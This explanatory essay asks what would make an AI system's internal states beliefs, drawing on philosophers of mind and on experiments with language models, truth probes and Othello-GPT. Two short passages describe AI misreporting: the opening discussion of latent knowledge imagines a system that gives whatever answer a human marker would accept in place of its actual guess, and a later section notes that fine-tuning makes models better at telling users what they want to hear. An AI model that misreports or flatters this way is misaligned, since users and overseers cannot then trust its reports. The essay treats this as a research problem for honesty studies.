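# What makes a representation a belief: justification, inference and understanding in artificial systems

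## Belief, representation and reasons: what is being asked

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has whenever they take something to be the case. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the examples of believing that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. The term does not imply the doubt that "I believe so" can imply in conversation. Nor does a person have to be thinking about something to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that most of what an adult believes is far from their thoughts at any one time. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses, and someone else may hope, fear or doubt the same proposition.

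Present-day AI systems have internal states that carry information about the world and help cause what the systems write and do. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any of these states is a belief, and about what such a state would need to be one.

The disagreement has practical consequences. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest AI system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and they prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce one. Their main example is a program that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Suppose someone asks it whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The program might give its own best guess, or it might give whatever answer a human marker would accept.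 An engineer who looks inside the program finds only numbers that vary with the weather. To tell which kind of answer the program gave, the engineer has to know what would make some state inside it the program's guess about the sunshine.

### A tree ring, a map and a person

*Wilfrid Sellars, sensory experience and the 'myth of the given'*, Globeistan's essay on an American philosopher whose work comes up throughout this subject, uses the example of a felled oak. If the oak has 75 rings, we can conclude that it was 75 years old. The rings give information to anyone who can read them, but they are a side effect of growth and are not about anything. If one very dry year had left no ring, a forester who counted 74 would get the age wrong, but the mistake would be the forester's and not the tree's.

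A map that shows a river north of a mountain misrepresents the land if the river runs to the south. This possibility of error separates representing something from merely carrying information about it, and it is harder to explain than it looks. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue on reading representations from the internals of neural networks, recalls that A can be about B even when there is no B. This was a problem for philosophers who started from the idea that A represents B when A varies reliably with B, perhaps because B causes A. An old chart, for example, may show an island that never existed, so no island caused the mark.

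Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, appealed to function instead. On his view, a state represents that something is so when it belongs to a subsystem whose function is to enter that state only if it is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north slopes downward, so the magnets guide the bacteria away from surface water, where the oxygen is toxic to them. A bar magnet placed nearby could send them up into that water. Their internal magnets would then be pointing the wrong way, and they can be wrong in a sense that a tree ring can't, because they have a function.

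Dretske thought that belief requires a connected set of such systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour, so he did not conclude that bacteria have beliefs. He thought that exactly how rich the set must be was largely a matter of how to define "belief".

A paper map left in a drawer can be wrong about the course of a river, but it guides nobody's actions and doesn't change when surveyors discover the error. A person who believes that it will rain this afternoon can also be wrong, but they look at the sky again, bring in the washing, expect the match to be off, and can answer when a friend asks why they think so. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher, described a belief as a map by which we steer.

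### What beliefs ordinarily do

A belief is correct if and only if its content is true. If the day turns out sunny, someone who believed it would rain was mistaken, while someone who only wanted rain is disappointed. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", because a belief is supposed to match the world and a desire is not. Nishi Shah and David Velleman go further and argue that thinking of a state as a belief already involves holding it to the standard of truth.

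Beliefs also respond to evidence. Looking at a red shirt in what seems to be good light typically produces the belief that the shirt is red, and learning that the lamp was red ought to weaken that belief. Some philosophers hold that a state is not a belief if the creature that has it cannot rationally revise it. Delusions are a difficulty for this view, because deluded patients seem to believe things that no evidence will change.

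Beliefs combine with one another. If you believe that it will rain, and that rain means no match, you will normally come to believe that there will be no match. How thoroughly beliefs combine is an open question. If you move a mountain on a map, its distance from the coast changes at once, but if you alter one sentence in a written list of facts, the others stay the same until somebody works out the consequences. People seem to fall somewhere in between, because many of their beliefs shift together, yet they often end up with inconsistent ones.

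Beliefs guide action only in combination with other beliefs and desires. A person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep water off. So no single behaviour goes with the belief that it will rain, and some beliefs hardly show in behaviour at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and carefully hides that opinion.

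The last of the five marks is that a believer can be asked for reasons. It is the most contested, because infants and dogs cannot answer, yet most people would still say that a dog believes its dinner is in the bowl. A philosopher can treat giving reasons as part of belief or as something humans add to it, and whether an AI system counts as having beliefs depends a good deal on that choice.

### Three accounts of belief

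Philosophers have mostly explained belief in one of three ways. On a dispositional account, to believe that it will rain is to be disposed to act, and on some versions also to think and feel, as though it will rain. On a representational account, it is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the right part in reasoning and action. On an interpretationist account, a system believes that it will rain if attributing that belief to it, along with other beliefs and some desires, makes the best rational sense of what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from an interpretationist definition for an experimental test, but leave open whether it is the right account of belief.

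The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the main dispute with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His behaviour is ordinary in every respect, but nobody knows what is in his head. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can say so without knowing what is in his head. For a representationalist, he believes it only if something inside him represents the rule and functions as a belief. The representation alone is not enough, since one can represent a proposition in order to doubt it.

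The accounts overlap. Functionalists, who identify a belief by its typical causes and effects, may side with either camp on what lies inside a believer. Philosophers also disagree about whether belief requires consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have experiences, such as feeling surprise, among those that make up a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, read him as implying that a machine with the right behaviour and patterns of thought but no experience would be a borderline believer. They reply that most theories of belief do not require experience, and that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs without being sure they were conscious.

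### Justifying a belief and explaining its cause

In section 36 of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars wrote that when we call a state one of knowing, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where the question is whether people can justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. In this image, a claim's position depends on what supports it, what it supports, and what would count against it.

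Taken literally, Sellars's remark is about knowledge, which is more than belief, but John McDowell shows in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* that Sellars meant it more widely. Sellars treats an object's looking red to someone, or someone's thinking of a celestial city, in the same way as knowledge, though neither is a case of knowing anything about the object or the city. On McDowell's reading, whatever draws on a subject's concepts belongs in the space of reasons, and this includes false beliefs as well as true ones.

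Giving a person's reasons for a belief differs from explaining what caused it. Suppose a woman reads a barometer and believes that it will rain. A physiologist could explain her belief by describing the light that reached her eyes from the barometer and the nerve signals that followed. The woman herself would say that the pressure is falling and that falling pressure usually means rain. Her answer supports the conclusion that it will rain, but the physiologist's, as physiology, does not. If a blow to the head had caused the belief, the causal explanation could be just as complete, but she would have no reason to believe that it will rain.

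McDowell connects this with an argument he finds in both Sellars and Donald Davidson, one of the leading interpretationists. Mechanics makes an event intelligible by showing that it fits what regularly happens, whereas citing a person's reasons makes a belief intelligible by showing that it made sense for that person to hold it. Davidson suggests that this second kind of intelligibility is so distinctive that nobody will manage to define its concepts in terms drawn from elsewhere.

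Nick Zangwill says that someone who believes Q, and believes that if Q then P, *should* believe P, and that this "should" is part of the nature of belief. Functionalists disagree, saying that the first two beliefs typically *cause* the person to believe P. If a full enough account of the causes would also explain why the person should believe P, an engineer could in principle build a system with beliefs and check for them. If not, a machine might have all the right causes and it would still be unclear whether it has beliefs.

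Something can have a causal explanation and still have reasons. The woman at the barometer has good grounds for expecting rain, even though her expectation can also be explained by processes in her brain. So the fact that engineers can trace how a computer produced a sentence does not rule out that the sentence expresses a belief.

McDowell gives animals a middle position. A deer that runs from a wolf is responding to a real reason to run, but he argues that it cannot step back from the urge to flee and ask whether the danger is a good enough reason. He thinks language makes such reflection possible, and he reserves the space of reasons in its primary sense for creatures that have language.

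### How a language model works

Most of the AI systems in dispute are built on a language model. A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple calculations, that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers at "in" come to reflect "New" and "Orleans". A small network then changes the numbers at each token separately. The model computes its probabilities from the last token's numbers in the last layer. "Louisiana"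 should get a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they differ with every input. The computation also depends on the network's parameters, a second set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Philosophers draw a roughly similar distinction between a standing belief, which a person has even when asleep, and the occasions on which it comes to mind. The parallel is loose, but it suggests that someone looking for a model's beliefs could look in its parameters or its activations.

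Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model receives the opening of a passage, such as an encyclopedia article, and predicts the next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text produces a model that writes fluently. The second stage, called fine-tuning or post-training, trains the model to answer questions and follow instructions. In one common method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a model's answer as its belief. By 2026, developers were increasingly looking to this second stage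 for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Sceptics conclude from the first stage that a language model cannot know or believe anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a process selects for with how the resulting system succeeds. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and humans still came to track the truth about many things. Similarly, a model that must predict text about cities may do better if it internally tracks which claims about cities are true. This reply rebuts the sceptics' argument but does not show that language models have beliefs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model tracks truth in this way.

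Many models now write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before their final answer, so there is more to examine than the answer alone. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* describes such "reasoning" models as increasingly common and credits them with better results in mathematics. A written step can affect everything after it, because the model takes in its own earlier output as part of the text. The written steps may still be a poor guide to the calculation that produced the answer.

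The other development is tool use. A surrounding program detects output in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term "language agent" for a model combined with such a program and with files for memory and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants keep a running record of observations in plain English. The model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. One inhabitant started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there.

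Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something when a sentence to that effect stands in its memory record, and they find that nearly every theory of belief they consider allows for this. The sentence does have a belief-like job: the agent consults it, and it makes a difference to the plan. A critic can answer that the programmer gave the file that job, and that the model may be continuing a story about a party-giver without taking anything in the story to be so. Settling the matter means saying which further conditions the stored sentence would have to meet. Philosophers and experimenters have proposed at least eight, given here roughly from the least demanding to the most:

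- Attributing the belief makes the system's behaviour predictable. On a generous reading even a thermostat passes.
- The system uses the inner state in producing its behaviour. Researchers who find a pattern in a model's activations that matches the truth of sentences still have to show that the model relies on it.
- The system infers, which means that it accepts a conclusion because of its premises and not merely after them. Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise shows how hard it is to say what that "because" amounts to.
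- It has a justification, and the reasons it gives are the ones on which its answer depended. Researchers can now check this in part by tracing the steps inside a language model.
- It can be aware of its own error, like someone who reaches for a coin, finds none and realises that they were wrong.
- It is answerable to others for what it claims. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things owes nobody a defence.
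- Its responsiveness to reasons has become second nature through upbringing, as in the fable of a wolf that acquires reason.
- It understands what its symbols mean, which is what John Searle denied of the man who follows rules for Chinese characters in a closed room.

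## The thermostat: is belief whatever makes behaviour predictable?

The least demanding condition on belief is that attributing the belief makes a system's behaviour predictable, and the standard example is the thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) described one that turns the heating off when the room is a degree warmer than the setting, on when it is a degree cooler, and does nothing in between. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, the thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo and does not believe that it believes anything.

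McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He chose the example partly to provoke, and partly because a simple case shows more clearly what ascribing a belief involves. He wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, understand or repair the machine. One day the upstairs of his house was too hot. One possible explanation was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, and another was that the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. In fact a valve was stuck and neither thermostat was mistaken, but talking about beliefs had separated the possible faults in a way a plumber could use.

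McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even to someone who has its complete listing and could, in principle, simulate it without mentioning beliefs. His reasons were that people usually can't observe the program's current state, that the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and that a statement about beliefs can cover more situations than any finite number of simulations. He wanted the ascribed beliefs to be as consistent as possible, include the obvious consequences of some of them, change in reasonable ways, and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals. If two ascriptions explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so we shouldn't ascribe any to a stone. He compared the task to breaking a cipher, where a second solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short, though nobody proves that the first is the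 only one.

### Searle's complaint

In *Can Computers Think?*, John Searle called the thermostat claim his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers. In the passage, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he says he admires McCarthy's courage in making such claims and recalls once asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed the same three beliefs.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues that when people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, they are using a metaphor, one that comes naturally because our tools are extensions of our purposes. A science of the mind has to separate minds from everything else, and Searle insists that the difference must lie in the systems themselves. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as having none.

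McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answered that he had never said all machinery believes. Telephones and light switches do not, he argued, because ascribing beliefs to them is not the best way to express what we know about them. A thermostat sometimes qualifies. If you tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will correctly expect the furnace to go off. McCarthy also compared the thermostat to 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if sets never had more than one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

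This answers the charge that McCarthy's view attributes beliefs to everything. It does less to meet Searle's demand for a difference in the systems themselves, because how useful it is to talk about a system's beliefs depends on what the speaker already knows. Talking about the thermostat's beliefs is useful to the child, for example, but not to the heating engineer.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, kept the predictive test and argued that its result is an objective fact about the system. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you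 treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want, and you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

The main rule for attributing beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. False beliefs need a special explanation, and they arise among true ones. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that the stool is less than a yard away. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense.

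Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that even a lectern would count as a believer on this view. The lectern in his lecture room could be described as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. From this description, one can correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excluded the lectern because people already knew it would do nothing and had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave them no new predictive power.

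An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance for a thermostat either, and Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, extended this point to people. Suppose Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone, so that we were as simple to them as thermostats are to us. It would seem that, to them, we are not believers. Dennett replied that they would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone. But countless other finger motions, or an order from another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. The Martians would miss what all these cases share, which is that somebody wanted the shares and believed this was how to get them. How well the intentional stance would work doesn't depend on whether anyone chooses to adopt it.

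*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test than predictive success. Its "unity condition" requires an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires to cover a range of cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal, for example, looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers all of these occasions, but on each of them the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat seems to fail the test, because the same small mechanism explains every occasion on which the switch closes.

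Dennett agreed that the thermostat is a degenerate case of belief, and he used it to show what a better case would need. The same device could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, so strictly, he said, we should not credit it with beliefs about heat. We can say only that it takes some A to be too F or too G, and wants to correct it. In terms of McCarthy's cipher, the thermostat's behaviour is like a message so short that many solutions fit.

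Suppose engineers give the thermostat an eye that can recognise people shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives its inner states more ways to arise and more uses as premises in further reasoning, and makes the device harder to install as the controller of anything else. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practically possible. Dennett conceded that others always remain possible in principle, but said that at this point the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

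Dennett's test is based on prediction, but it also indirectly restricts what can be inside a believer, because a device can behave as flexibly as the enriched thermostat only if it has a complicated interior and many connections to its surroundings. Searle could still object that no amount of such machinery amounts to understanding, which is what his Chinese room is meant to show. Others accept Dennett's approach but want less emphasis on the interpreter. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find Dennett's account too interpretivist, and looks for good explanatory reasons to regard an AI system as an agent.

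### Dispositions and a machine that looks everything up

Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional view also sets the inner mechanism aside, but it defines belief by the believer's dispositions rather than by how well an observer can predict their behaviour. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there when they want one, to conclude that Jennifer is close to some beer if they learn she is standing beside the fridge, and to feel surprise if the fridge turns out to be empty. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, could have the same dispositions and so the same belief. The thermostat has very few of them, which explains why calling it a believer seems strained but not quite meaningless.

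For language models, Schwitzgebel suggests a reduced notion, written "belief*", that leaves out dispositions to have experiences. A model believes* something if it consistently affirms it, relies on it where relevant, rarely denies it, and draws straightforward conclusions from it. In 2023 he found GPT-4 too inconsistent to believe* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, but thought it might well believe* that Paris is the capital of France. When he told it that the capital was Nice, it contradicted him. He also expects that people will soon drop the asterisk and simply say that models "believe" things.

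In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that challenges any account of the mind based only on behaviour. Its programmers write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and store them in the machine. When someone types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are all sensible, and an observer who treats it as well informed and helpful will predict them well. Block held that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking. If he is right, whether something thinks depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

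The most common reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, there would be 10⁹⁰ different sequences after 30 turns, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block can answer that the size doesn't matter, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary case can refute such a claim. But the reply still supports a more modest position. If no machine we could build would behave sensibly across so many situations by looking up answers, then success across many situations remains good evidence of some other kind of process. No language model has room for such a table, although a model may well have memorised its answers to familiar questions.

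A follower of Dennett can also point out that the machine has no contact with its surroundings. Its table was complete before today, so it can't tell anyone whether it is raining. Block could reply by giving the machine a camera and a table of responses to every possible sequence of images. Schwitzgebel's view offers a better answer, because it includes dispositions of thought as well as of speech. A person who learns that the fridge is empty changes their mind about the beer, and that one change affects what they say and do from then on. The machine moves to another place in its table, where the programmers have written out every later reply separately. But anyone who gives this answer concedes most of Block's point, because they no longer treat outward behaviour as the whole of belief.

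### One number behind sixteen answers

Dennett's test becomes an experiment if someone specifies exactly what should predict what. Smolin and Wilder did this for language models by proposing that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single hidden number should account for its answers to many different questions on that subject.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and in every case the model had to judge something the text did not reveal. In the medical domain, it read a profile of a real patient from a United States health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most of the players try to work out who the hidden werewolves are. The players were other language models, and the model saw the game as one of them would have seen it, then judged whether a particular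 other player was a werewolf. In the third domain, it read descriptions of two conditions in a social science experiment and judged whether the first had produced the higher average response.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision between two options. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. Four gave a threshold, such as screening anyone whose probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. Four offered a bet, and four stated how many times worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. The last three groups were matched, so that a threshold of 20 per cent, a bet that wins four points or loses one, and a missed case four times as bad as a needless screening all call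 for the same decision from someone who maximises the expected result.

The hidden number, *z*, lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how strongly the model takes the answer to be yes. For each decision prompt, Smolin and Wilder linked *z* to the model's choice with this equation:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It is 0 at 50 per cent and rises with the probability. For a given prompt, α and β are the same in every case. Together they fix the threshold, the value of *z* at which the model outputs yes half the time. β must be positive, so a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely, and a larger β makes the choice change more sharply around the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent and *z* is 0.6. The model then outputs yes about 99.5 per cent of the time if β is 3, but only about 71 per cent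 of the time if β is 0.5. A separate rule links *z* to the model's stated probabilities, which equal *z* on average.

Without restrictions like these, the test would be empty, because a single real number can encode any behaviour if the decoding rule can be arbitrarily complicated. Attributing beliefs on that basis would be as uninformative as attributing them to the lectern.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on about 64 per cent of the cases, used another 16 per cent to decide when to stop fitting, and tested the result on the remaining 20 per cent. For each new case they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95),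 where guessing would get 50 per cent. They also accounted for between 60 and 90 per cent of the variation in answers (R²). Less capable models scored much lower on both measures. Their choices still tended to rise with *z*, but weakly and noisily. Allowing a second hidden number, or a more flexible curve in place of the equation, made almost no difference to the predictions for any of the nine models.

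In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder checked whether the equation applied to prompts and domains not used to fit it. They used the same α and β for all the threshold, bet and cost prompts, and put the threshold each prompt implied directly into the equation. They fitted it on two of the three kinds of prompt and predicted the third, then did the same with the three domains, and finally held out a kind of prompt and a domain together. For the most capable models, the concordance stayed close to 1 and R² stayed between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions became considerably worse. Attributing beliefs to the lectern never helped anyone predict anything new, but an observer who had only seen a model bet on werewolves and experiments could use the equation to predict whom it would screen for kidney disease.

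### A stated 60 per cent and four bets

Suppose a model states a 60 per cent chance that a player called Jamie is a werewolf, and is then offered four bets. Each bet loses one point if Jamie is not a werewolf and wins *r* points if Jamie is, so its expected gain is 0.6*r* − 0.4. The table gives the result for the four values of *r* in the experiment, with a model that states 15 per cent for comparison.

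| Points won if Jamie is a werewolf | Break-even probability | Expected gain at 60% | Expected gain at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | +0.8 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 20% | +2.0 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | +5.0 | +0.5 |
| 19 | 5% | +11.0 | +2.0 |

At 60 per cent the model should accept all four bets, and at 15 per cent only the two with the largest prizes. If it states 60 per cent but turns down the two-point bet, its choice is inconsistent with what it said, which might suggest that it had no belief to begin with.

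Smolin and Wilder resist that conclusion, and their equation shows why. If a model accepts two-point bets only when *z* is above 0.7, it will decline at 60 per cent and accept at 80, much as people who dislike risk do, and anyone who knows its threshold can predict both choices. No threshold would help if the model accepted such bets at 60 per cent and declined them at 80, or chose at random whatever *z* was. In the experiment, shifted thresholds were common among weaker models, which often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose thresholds were closest to those in the instructions. For the best models, the single stated probability also had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

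So a model can pass the main test even though its stated probabilities and its bets are on different scales. That is reasonable, since people are inconsistent in this way too. But for weaker models, a good prediction then shows only that something orders the cases in roughly the same way across prompts. The claim that the model acts on the probability it states rests on the strongest models and the transfer results.

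### What the number belongs to

A model's answer can vary from one run to the next because its reasoning text varies. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five stretches of reasoning about each case. They then drew five independent probability estimates from the end of each stretch, making 750 per model and domain. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which stretch of reasoning preceded them. In a further experiment, they drew answers to all 16 prompts from each of 20 stretches. An answer was better predicted by other answers from the same stretch than by answers from a different one, sometimes by a wide margin, though answers from a different stretch usually had some predictive value too.

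The hidden number therefore comes partly from training and partly from what the model has just written. This leaves open whether the believer is the model, a single run or a persona. The branching result is also evidence against treating the models as tables of fixed answers, because the text a model writes along the way changes its later answers together.

It does not follow that a number resembling *z* exists inside the model. Smolin and Wilder estimate *z* entirely from outputs, and they leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, which only looking inside the model could reveal. All 16 prompts also told the model to give its reasoning before its answer. A model could write "about 15 per cent" each time, compare that figure with the threshold in the prompt and choose accordingly. Its decisions would then agree because it made a similar estimate each time, not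 because it held a standing opinion about the patient. This distinction matters to someone who thinks of beliefs as stored states, but not to an interpretationist.

An ordinary risk calculator shows the remaining gap more clearly. Suppose a programmer writes a formula that turns a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking history into a probability of kidney disease, and adds a rule that compares the result with whatever threshold the user enters. One number would predict all of the calculator's decisions perfectly, better than it predicts any language model's. Few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill. Its range is narrower than the language models', since it can't handle a game of Werewolf, and on Dennett's view range is what matters. But most of the experiment's score measures consistency, which is easy to achieve in a device built for a single job.

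Smolin and Wilder also tested only single decisions, each about one yes-or-no unknown. Their example game has two werewolves among eight players, so evidence against Jamie should lower the probability that most of the others are werewolves. They did not test whether the model's probabilities change in this way. A model could pass by having a perfectly predictable probability for each player, even if those probabilities added up to five werewolves instead of two.

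## The truth probe: when stored information is used as a belief

Smolin and Wilder estimated their hidden number from what models wrote. Other researchers look for beliefs in a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why this is attractive. Economists can find out how likely a person thinks an event is by paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. But an engineer can read every number inside a model, change any of them, and rerun the same prompt from the same starting state, which nobody can do with a person.

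The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that reads a property off the activations. To make a truth probe, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false and runs each one through the language model. The researcher then records the activations in one layer, often at the last token, because attention has by then gathered information from the whole statement. The probe receives only these numbers and never the statement itself. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

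P(true) = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *h* is the list of activations minus their average over the training statements, and *w* is the list of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the known answers as closely as possible. Researchers call *w* a "truth direction" because the further a statement's activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

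Real models have thousands of activations at each token. Suppose a model had only two, and a researcher trained a probe on the first two statements below and got the weights (2, 1).

| Statement | Activations | *w* · *h* | Probability from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 1) | 5 | 99% |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−2, −1) | −5 | 1% |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (−2, 1) | −3 | 5% |
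| Paris is not in France (false) | (2, −1) | 3 | 95% |

The probe is right about both training statements and wrong about the other two. In this example, the first activation tracks whether the city and the country belong together, and the second tracks whether the statement is true. The two always agree on statements without "not", so nothing in the training data could have led the probe to ignore the first. The weights (0, 1) would have got all four statements right.

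### Information that the model doesn't need

Even a probe that is right about every statement shows only that the network contains the information. A forester can read an oak's age from its rings, but the oak doesn't use them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that neural networks can also carry information they don't need. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations about 80 per cent of the time, almost as often as for networks trained on a mixture of tenses. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word representations. When the networks started with random ones instead, the probe's accuracy fell to just over 60 per cent, where guessing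 would get 50.

In a simpler experiment, the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The networks were older and smaller than today's language models, but the argument doesn't depend on their size. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes.

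### The board inside a move predictor

An early experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the position of the discs already on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and nothing in the training data stated the rules or described a board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. To check that the model hadn't memorised the games, they trained another copy without any games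 that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25 per cent on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, they took a position and adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. This changed which moves should be legal. If the edited board had *N* legal moves, they took the model's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Measured against the edited board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. For boards that could never arise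 in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model's predictions followed the edited board, even though the moves in its input led to a different one.

The probe in this experiment was a small neural network, because linear probes had done badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, whereas one for "black", "white" and "empty" had never done better than 75 per cent. Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a single list of numbers to the activations in each layer, leaving only 0.10 errors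 on average.

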